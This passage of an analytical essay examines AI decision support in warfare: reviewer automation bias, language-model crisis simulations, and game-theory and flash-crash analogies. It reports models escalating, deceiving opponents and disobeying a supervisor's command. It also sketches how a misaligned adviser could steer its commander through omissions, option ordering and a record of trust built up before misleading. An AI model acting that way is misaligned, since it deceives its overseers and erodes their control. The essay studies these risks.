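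How strict reviewers should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the third row, the review prevents 40 wrong strikes but also blocks 90 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed target. That condition is easy to meet for a suspected militant asleep at home, because the army can look again the next day, but when a missile is flying towards a ship, wrongly rejecting the warning may be fatal.

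A second reviewer who also catches 40 per cent would cut the 60 remaining errors to 36 if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. If both look at the same wrong label on the same screen, the number may stay close to 60.

The catch rate *c* is lower than 92 per cent, even though the cadets followed wrong advice only 8 per cent of the time. The study counts a cadet as biased only if the AI's advice led him or her to a wrong answer. It leaves out cases in which a cadet made the same mistake alone and the AI agreed, but in a target room those proposals would go through. Such shared errors are the hardest to catch. Holbrook and colleagues' volunteers almost never reconsidered an answer that the robot had confirmed, although more than a quarter of the students' first answers were wrong.

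Reviewers probably also catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong half the time, which gives an attentive person reason to stay alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment*, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors. Then 60 wrong proposals pass. If better software cuts the error rate to 2 per cent but reviewers relax and catch only 10 per cent of errors, 18 pass, compared with 12 if they had stayed as vigilant. Fewer errors still pass with the better software, unless the military uses it to make many more proposals. With 5,000 proposals, 90 errors would pass.

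A military could measure both *c* and *f* in exercises by mixing in proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many proposals reviewers stop.

### Do the volunteers stand for officers?

In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public, arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft in practice and that there was no reason to expect the public to do this differently. Their later work with cadets counts against that assumption, since the cadets made less than half as many automation-bias errors as the public. Results from the general public probably overstate how readily trained people would follow bad advice on a task they know well.

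Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for serving officers. They are students with a few months or years of training, and only 45 per cent of those invited finished the survey, for which they received a tiny amount of course credit. The studies of serving officers measured opinions, and the one that measured future officers' behaviour used a game about aircraft shapes. None of the public experiments covered here had serving officers approve or reject realistic target proposals.

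Some features of real work would make people less careful than they were in the experiments. Holbrook and colleagues' volunteers could take as long as they liked once the photograph had reappeared, whereas officers in Gaza described checks of about 20 seconds. Holbrook and colleagues also say their task was not particularly stressful, and suspect that stress would increase trust in the machine. The volunteers had no superior demanding more targets. None of the machines gave a long argument for its answer, which a language model can do.

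Other features of real operations would make people more careful. Officers normally see how earlier recommendations turned out at least some of the time, can call a colleague, and may face an inquiry if they are wrong. Even in a game, the volunteers showed some restraint by changing a first answer of "civilian" to "enemy" less readily than the reverse, so bad advice to kill may be somewhat less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire. But targeting systems label most proposed targets as enemies before a reviewer sees them, so the reviewer may never form a first answer of "civilian".

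Soldiers who are held accountable may also become less careful if they can blame the machine, a fear that the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* attributes to pessimists. The volunteers in these studies were not accountable to anyone and had no blame to shift, so the experiments cannot test this.

Trained crews do make such errors. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The system's automated tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft failed, and crews usually left the system in its automatic settings. The organisation had, in effect, already told its people to rely on the machine. *What is Human in Judgment* similarly argues that procedures which instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies could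 do harm even if no individual is biased.

### What training and screen design can change

Nobody in these studies trained a randomly chosen group to resist bad advice and compared it with an untrained group. The case for training therefore rests on the difference between cadets and the public, and on accident histories. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, draw on incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Airbus and Boeing aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences to argue that training, design and procedures can all reduce automation bias. Accident histories can show what went wrong, but not how much a particular training course would have helped.

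Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and others of "cognitive forcing functions", which are interface features that make people think before they accept an answer. Examples include making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, and showing the recommendation only when they ask for it. These features reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals.

Having people decide before they see the machine's advice may be harder to apply to targeting. The drone volunteers chose an answer before the robot spoke, yet most of them changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first helps only if people have evidence of their own to return to, and the volunteers had a fading memory of a picture. Students who were more confident in their first answer kept it more often. This suggests that a reviewer with an independent photograph, and time to study it, would gain more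 from deciding first than one who sees only the system's summary.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment*, found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations alone did less well. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A display that gives three plausible reasons for a target may therefore make a reviewer more confident without making the target more likely to be real.

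All of these measures take time. If a unit adds a compulsory pause before each recommendation but keeps its daily quota of targets, its reviewers will have to make up the time, most likely by spending less of it on the checks that the pause was supposed to encourage.

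## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

In the automation-bias experiments, the researchers supplied the machine's advice themselves, so the results don't show what a real language model would recommend. Other researchers have studied that by describing a crisis between rival states to language models and recording which actions the models choose. Most of these simulations leave out the person who would have to approve those actions.

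### Two early studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, created eight fictional nations and had copies of one language model run all of them for 14 turns, each representing a day. They tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. Another model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. The prompt stated that the models' actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

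To compare games, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six categories of severity, numbered 1 to 6, and gave category *x* a score of 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4. De-escalation scores −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. A nation's score for a turn is the sum of its actions' scores.

All five models scored above zero from the first turn, and none had a significant drop in score over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the games that began without conflict, although most of the other rises were not statistically significant. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict these jumps.

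Nuclear strikes made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the games without an initial conflict. This came to an average of 1.2 strikes per game, because the eight nations took almost 600 actions in each. GPT-4-Base launched nuclear strikes in about 7 per cent of its actions, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario.

The escalation score is a poor guide to which model is most dangerous. In the same peaceful starting scenario, GPT-4 had an average score of 9.78 and took no violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44 but attacked other nations, sometimes with nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher largely because it took about three times as many actions, and each act of posturing raised its score.

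*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts, which Rivera and colleagues had not done. In its war game, 214 national-security experts, mostly with an American perspective, formed 48 teams to advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats, and the teams recommended a response and rules for using a new AI weapon. By the second move, the president had used the weapon, it had misfired and there were Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, writing out a team's discussion before choosing.

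GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did; GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Expert teams that began with restraint turned aggressive in the second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. There were only 48 human teams, so the true figure for experts could be as high as 78 per cent and the gap may be small.

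Lamparth and colleagues also found that the simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate, and that describing them all as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. A commander who asked such a system for a range of views would get the same view several times. The researchers also tested the effect of including the president's priorities in the briefing, which were to protect American lives, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with these priorities than without them. It apparently gave more weight to the two goals ranked above avoiding escalation, as an officer might.

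### Payne's nuclear crises

The models in both studies are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They were free to act differently from what they had announced.

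At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

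The models misled each other. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. Claude's matched 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases in the middle of the escalation ladder and in 60 per cent near the top. Unlike a typical bluffer, who threatens more than he means to do, Claude did more than it had threatened, after building a record of doing what it announced on small matters.

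GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three quarters of them. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Still, a test that used only open-ended games would have made this model look more peaceful than it was.

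Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe the alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that followed Payne's study. All-out nuclear war, the most serious outcome, happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The other two cases came from a rule that Payne included to imitate accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war. In the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic objects that Payne's totals still count these as the model's behaviour. The objection to the totals is fair, though Payne explains the accidents in his text. The accidents do not affect the finding that no model made concessions.

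The absence of concessions in Payne's game may reflect sensible play under its scoring rules as much as a dislike of backing down. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ends the game. A concession that the other side does not match loses ground immediately, and players get no credit for cities left standing. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game because of its restraint, which most governments would probably prefer in an adviser. The scoring rules are only part of the explanation, because real governments also fear losing ground and sometimes give way.

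### Simulations that ask for advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, comes closer to what an adviser does. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a real country in 151 written scenarios. The researchers repeated every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the choices were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

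No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests threats this often could help make them seem normal.

The gap between Payne's 95 per cent of games and this 2 per cent of answers arises partly because a low rate per answer can produce a high rate per game. A game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices on average. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, at least one of 31 choices would be nuclear in 47 per cent of games. But the choices in a crisis are not independent, and this calculation explains at most half of the gap.

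The recommendations also varied for reasons a commander would not see. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, which the models cited in their reasons. A staff officer could easily detect the instability by asking several times, but a stable answer is not necessarily a safe one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

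Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate, so a launch always guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. In Japanese, it often reasoned about moral costs that were not in the prompt. In another test with an English prompt, launches were recommended in 93 per cent of runs with an instruction to reason in English and 37 per cent with an instruction to reason in Japanese. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch only when its side was losing badly, and then in 90 per cent of runs. Five of the nine models recommended a launch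 in most runs in every language.

### One model, four results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to hold the model fixed and change the test.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with defeat at a fixed time | Every game |
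| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a board game, with no possible retaliation | 100% of English runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Under 2% of answers |

The results for GPT-5.2 depend heavily on what the prompt presents as winning and on whether restraint is one of the ways to win, so no single number here measures how warlike the model is. Military users would write their own prompts and connect the model to their own data, which could change its behavior again. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configuration separately.

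These designs also omit what makes human leaders hesitate. Nobody dies in a simulation, and Touchent told the models that they were playing a game, partly because several refused when he asked about nuclear strikes directly. Lamparth and colleagues' experts were not risking any lives either. The experts offer a human comparison that Payne's and Jensen's studies lack, but they played a different game, so it is unclear whether they would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models.

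Simulations are good at revealing behaviour that someone should investigate before buying a system. They are much worse at showing that a system is safe, because a model that behaves well in one scenario may behave differently when the prompt adds a deadline. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* goes further, stating that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory military decisions.

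The lack of a human approver in these simulations matters most for advisory systems. If a model proposes a nuclear threat and the president rejects the proposal, no threat is made. Rivera and colleagues feared that leaders might come to rely on a model and carry out its proposals with little thought, so that the model would in practice be making the decisions. None of these simulations measured whether that happens, and Jensen and colleagues leave the effect on human decisions to future research.

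### When the adviser has another goal

In the cases so far, the models were working for their own side, however badly. Payne's models deceived their opponents, but a loyal adviser might do the same in a game of nuclear bargaining. A misaligned adviser, by contrast, might deceive its own commander. Its false statements, and the truths it chose to report, would all serve its goal, whereas the false report about the Chinese ship was an error with no known purpose.

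A model's hidden preference need not be warlike. Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 prefer avoiding escalation to winning, and that it acted on this preference while its side lost. He cannot prove this from outside the company, and the model also tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, which could explain much of its behaviour. Many people would welcome a preference for avoiding escalation, but if Payne is right, a government that had asked for honest advice on defending an ally would not have received it. The government would also have had trouble telling a hidden preference from a bad forecast.

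Suppose an enemy has corrupted an advisory system so that it tends to prolong a border conflict. The commander still approves every action. The system reports that enemy lorries are moving towards the border but omits that they do so every Thursday. It labels the movement a "build-up", where a neutral analyst would have called it a "delivery". It then lists three ways to attack the convoy, with the least destructive first so that the commander feels cautious in choosing it, and leaves out the option of watching for another day.

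Every sentence on the screen might be true. A lawyer could approve the strike, and a second analyst would confirm the lorries' position. Checking facts is a good defence against invented ones but does little against omissions, because the reviewer has to think of the missing question. Jensen and colleagues' study suggests how much a list of options can leave out. When they reran some of the questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14, the model proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had not allowed. The study tested models, not commanders, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it in people.

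### A pattern that no single approval shows

A patient adviser could make the problem harder by keeping each step small. Suppose a commander faces 200 decisions, each with two options that are about equally good, one more forceful than the other. The commander is busy and takes whichever option comes first 70 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the adviser changes only the order of the options.

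| How often the forceful option comes first | Lists with the forceful option first | Forceful options approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 120 | 108 |
| 100% | 200 | 140 |

In the last row, the commander approves forceful actions 40 more times than he would with an even-handed adviser. He could defend each approval because the two options were about equally good, so a review of any single proposal would find nothing wrong.

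A review of all 200 lists would expose an adviser that always puts the forceful option first, because chance alone would almost never produce that order 200 times in a row. An adviser that puts it first 60 per cent of the time is harder to detect. An even-handed adviser would put the forceful option first in 120 or more of 200 lists about three times in a thousand, so that result would be suspicious, but it would reach 60 per cent or more in a sample of 50 lists about one time in ten. The slighter tilt also has less effect, adding only eight forceful actions in this example, though how much those eight matter depends on what they are.

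The calculation assumes that reviewers know what an even-handed adviser would do, and in war they usually don't. In a month when the enemy is attacking, the forceful option may rightly come first more often. Officers could get a rough standard by having staff draft their own options for a random sample of cases and comparing them with the software's. This takes up staff time that the software was meant to save, and it works only if the staff do not get all their information from the same system.

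In Payne's crisis games, Claude Sonnet 4 was mostly truthful at low levels of escalation and misleading at high ones, and its opponents failed to adjust. An adviser that treated its own users this way would build an excellent record before misleading them in a serious crisis. Reviewers would probably have relaxed by then, even though a long record of good advice about lorries is weak evidence that advice on nuclear threats will be sound.

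### Evidence that AI can persuade

Selective advice works better if the adviser is also persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems competed with human persuaders. The humans included professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

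The experts then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still lost. They matched the AI only after coaching, and only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. That ability is also a main reason armed forces want these systems.

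*Artificial Influence* (2023) gives other reasons to expect AI to be persuasive. A system can write many versions of a message and select the one most likely to work, it never tires, and it can learn from huge numbers of earlier conversations. If developers rewarded an advisory system whenever commanders approved its proposals, it might learn which wording gets approval without anyone intending it to manipulate them. The adviser would then be misaligned, and its users might see the rising approval rate as a sign of quality.

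Still, conditions in the experiments differed from those in a headquarters. The participants chatted by text and were not responsible for lives. A commander has other advisers, can ask a colleague to argue the opposite, and may have learned to distrust a fluent briefing. An adviser that supplies more relevant and accurate information should also persuade more often, so persuasiveness is not in itself a fault. But people may be more guarded with someone openly arguing a case than with software that seems only to summarise reports. The experiments do not show how these differences balance out.

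There is little direct evidence of such steering in real military use. The published accounts of Lavender, the Minab school and the Chinese ship describe errors, loose rules and skipped checks, but none describes an adviser pursuing a goal its users had not set. The concern rests on simulations, experiments on persuasion, and faults that researchers have produced in advanced models under test. The published accounts would probably not reveal steering even if it had occurred, because they cover particular strikes or total numbers of targets. The evidence would be in the facts and options a system left out over hundreds of proposals, and armed forces do not normally publish those records.

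## How much of the danger comes from rival armies and how much from AI

An AI adviser that secretly steers its commander is faulty. But a commander may also skip checks because he fears an enemy who skips them, even when the software on both sides works as its users intend. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model of how two sensible armies can both end up skipping checks.

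### Two armies, two speeds of review

Suppose two hostile armies use decision-support systems. Each must choose between careful review, in which officers check each of the system's proposals against an independent source, and fast review, in which they approve most proposals within seconds. Neither army knows what the other will choose. The numbers in the table are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that army.

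| | Army B is careful | Army B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Army A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Army A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

When two rival armies are both careful, they make few mistakes and neither gains an advantage. If only one is fast, it strikes first and more often, and the careful side suffers. If both are fast, neither gains an advantage and both make more mistakes.

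If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Fast review is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose fast review and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The choices depend only on the order of the four numbers, so changing the 4 to 40 would not affect what either side does.

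Nobody in this example is careless or deceived, and neither wiser commanders nor a more loyal AI would help. A loyal adviser that knew these numbers would tell A to be fast, and B's loyal adviser would tell B the same. Both armies would control their AI in the engineers' sense, but both governments would get a result they did not want.

The model also contains no AI, and two armies with paper files could face the same choice. AI matters because it can change the payoffs. It probably increases what a lone fast army can gain, because it lets an army cut its review time much further. It could also reduce the harm, if software became so good at checking that fast review caught as many errors as careful review. Two fast armies would then get close to 3 each, and the race would leave them little worse off.

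### When wrong strikes cost enough

An army that is fast while its rival is careful might be harmed by its own errors. It might bomb an ally's convoy, waste scarce missiles on parked trucks, or bring another country into the war. Suppose these errors reduce its gain from 4 to 2.5. If B is careful, A now gets 3 by being careful and only 2.5 by being fast, so it stays careful. Mutual care is now stable, meaning that neither army can do better by switching on its own.

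Mutual haste is stable too, however, because an army that faces a fast enemy still gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. Which of the two happens depends on what each army expects. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, its average results are

careful: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

fast: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Careful review is better only when *p*, the probability that the enemy is also careful, is more than two thirds. An army that is 60 per cent sure that its enemy will be careful would therefore choose to be fast, even though it would prefer both sides to be careful.

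Both armies must also lose something from errors. If errors reduce A's gain from exploiting a careful enemy to 2.5 but B can still get 4, B will be fast whatever A does, and A will then be fast too. A government can remove its own army's temptation to exploit a careful enemy by punishing that army's mistakes, but this doesn't make the enemy careful.

An army may face few consequences for civilian deaths in an enemy town unless its own government, courts or allies hold it to account. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab school more than seven months after the strike. An army that expects few consequences for such a mistake has a gain closer to 4 than to 2.5. Publishing such findings promptly could therefore affect how carefully officers review the next target, as well as telling the families what happened.

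This version makes a questionable assumption: it subtracts 1.5 points for errors when only one army is fast, but leaves each army's score at 2 when both are. If it subtracted 1.5 in both cases, two fast armies would get 0.5 each, and careful review would be better whatever the enemy did. With errors counted, the armies still have a reason to race only if the 2 already includes them, or if errors do less harm when the enemy is making them too. The second is plausible, since a public under attack may forgive more, but nobody has measured it.

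Real armies also face each other repeatedly. With the original numbers, an army that switches to fast review gains one point in that round. If its enemy responds by being fast from then on, the first army loses one point in every later round. Staying careful is worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of leading to another, because the army can then expect at least one more round on average. Restraint therefore has some chance in a long rivalry. It has much less in a war that one side expects to win on the first day, and it works only if each army can tell when the other has stopped checking.

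### Scharre's flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks armies could end up in such a race over AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he recalled that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, had asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to "Terminators" that chose badly but more quickly. Work was describing the army that gets 1 in the table. Scharre fears an arms race in speed, in which armies drop human checks they would rather keep.

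Some evidence suggests that governments see the choice this way. The American policy group ARI describes two successive US administrations as treating AI adoption as a race and expecting more harm from moving slowly than from moving before they have solved problems of safety and oversight. In the model, an army's belief in this is enough to start the race. But armies are slower and more resistant to change than the model's players. Scharre says the Air Force's drone pilots wear flight suits in cockpits on the ground because being a pilot matters so much to them, and that many American officers want to keep people in the loop.

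Scharre's worst case is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before people can stop it. He described it in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), borrowing the idea from the "flash crash" that hit the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

### Twenty minutes in the stock market

The standard account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. Prices had already fallen that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same fund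 had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that did consider price.

Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and hold little for long. They soon started selling what they had bought, often to each other. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The fund's program sold faster because trading had risen, although much of that trading was the same contracts changing hands again. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

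At 2:45:28, the exchange's safety system stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Selling slowed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders a chance to enter or change orders. It had an interest in saying so, but the regulators describe the same sequence. A single case cannot prove that the market would have kept falling without the pause.

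Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash to attribute to the fast traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In a later version of the paper, they found that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. American prosecutors later charged a British trader with placing large orders that he planned to cancel, which may have added to the pressure on prices. The crash had several causes, and a person chose the most important setting on the selling program. The regulators note that a customer making a large trade must choose how much human judgment to involve.

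### A flash war with people in the loop

Scharre worries mainly about weapons that act without approval. But the loop that drove the crash, in which a program treated the effects of its own actions as independent information, could also arise between two advisory systems whose users approve every step.

Suppose countries A and B each have software that recommends an alert level one step above the enemy's, on a scale of ten. A moves to level 1 after an ambiguous report, so B's software recommends level 2. A's software detects more radar activity and recommends level 3, and so on to level 10. Each officer who approves a step can point to a real enemy movement, but no one sees that his own side's last step caused it. If each step takes half a day, reaching level 10 takes five days, during which a minister might telephone the other capital. If each step takes ten minutes, it takes an hour and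 40 minutes.

Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined something similar in a fictional history of a limited nuclear war between the United States and China in 2024. Leaders on both sides authorise the war, neither side has used fully autonomous weapons, and nobody is quite sure afterwards what caused it. The story shows that a flash war need not involve autonomous weapons, though it is not evidence that such a war is likely. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, draws the same parallel for decision-support systems such as Palantir's Gotham. It wants armed forces to adopt safeguards like those regulators introduced after the crash. The best known are "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too far.

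### Where the analogy fails

Some differences between markets and wars make the comparison too alarming. Shares change hands in milliseconds, but missiles and aircraft take time to arrive. Scharre expects that even a highly automated exchange of missiles would last several hours and a ground invasion at least several days. He makes an exception for cyberattacks, which can take down a country's digital systems in seconds. Requiring human approval adds more time, even if each approval is hasty. Advisory systems could therefore cause something like the crash only over hours or days, and officials sometimes use such time well, as they did with the Chinese ship. Scharre thinks fully automated large-scale war is some 30 or 40 years away, mainly because armed forces are slow to reorganise around new technology.

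Other differences make the comparison too reassuring. The exchange could pause trading because everyone was trading on its system. No one has that kind of control over a war, and Scharre says there is no good way to call a timeout. Two enemies can agree on a ceasefire, but each has to trust the other to stop.

After the crash, the exchanges could also undo some of the damage, whereas nobody can cancel a strike on an apartment block. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, some of which had gone through at a penny or at $100,000 a share. According to the SEC, they cancelled only trades more than 60 per cent away from the reference price.

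Prices also tend to correct themselves because a share that becomes too cheap attracts buyers, whereas a strike that kills too many people provokes retaliation. Wars eventually subside through exhaustion or fear, but not within 20 minutes of a mistake.

The pauses in the crash are the part most relevant to the two-army model. The exchange's five-second halt applied to everyone trading those contracts, and it seems to have calmed them. Around the same time, many firms that normally buy and sell individual shares had their own systems stop automatically so that staff could check what was happening. These firms paused separately, and many then left the market, leaving so few buyers that some sellers got a penny a share. A careful pause could also do harm if one army stops alone and its enemy uses the delay to attack.

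### Armies, AI or the race itself

The model and the crash put much of the danger in the relation between rivals. Many writers put it somewhere else.

One common view, more an attitude than any one author's theory, is that the danger comes from armies and political choices and that AI is one more tool. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch came close to this view in his comments on Lavender. Much in the earlier cases supports it. Israeli commanders set the loose rules of engagement, and Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner in 1983 without modern AI.

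ARI objects that modern AI is a new kind of tool. The older Aegis and Patriot systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why they failed. A program that has learned from examples can fail without warning when conditions change, as when a model trained on aerial images of Houston is used on images of Russia. This is a good reason to treat AI as less predictable than a missile. But someone who blames politics for the danger can reply that a government still decides whether to send an untested program to war.

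A second group of writers thinks that an uncontrolled AI would be dangerous in any institution, and that armies only supply weapons. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a very capable system would have reasons to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, whatever its final goal, because both would help it achieve that goal. This would be true whether a bank or an army had built the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, keeping AI out of the army would not make anyone safe, because a sufficiently capable system could obtain weapons or do without them.

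According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that language models in simulated settings deceived people and took catastrophic actions without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's command. Because the simulations gave the models the missiles, the results suggest that some models may disobey when they have weapons, but not that a model without them, such as one used in a bank, could get them.

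The third account is the closest to the two-army model. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives even if the people at the front change places.

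In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that advises managers, and those that let it make more of the decisions grow faster. The others automate too or fall behind. Eventually the companies trade mainly with each other, too quickly for governments to follow, and use up things that people need to live. The story ends the same way in two other versions, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and one in which banks keep up by automating. Critch suggests that the pressure to compete acts like a thermostat, correcting anyone who departs from the course. A notice for Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes him as calling wars and economies relatively "obvious" examples of such processes.

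Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, people may lose influence without any AI seizing power. In a targeting cell, this could begin with staff cuts. Cutting a cell from 2,000 people to 20 means it needs far fewer people willing to do the work, and leaves far fewer who might question an order or talk to a journalist, as six Israeli officers did.

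Critics have replied to Critch that a company whose AI really served its owners would not use its resources to harm them, so the fault must lie in the AI. The two-army model answers part of this objection, because each army's AI can serve its own side faithfully and still help produce a result that is worse for both. But the objection has some force, because two loyal and capable advisers might also find an agreement that their governments had missed, or a way for each side to check that the other was keeping it.

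### Could AI make war less deadly?

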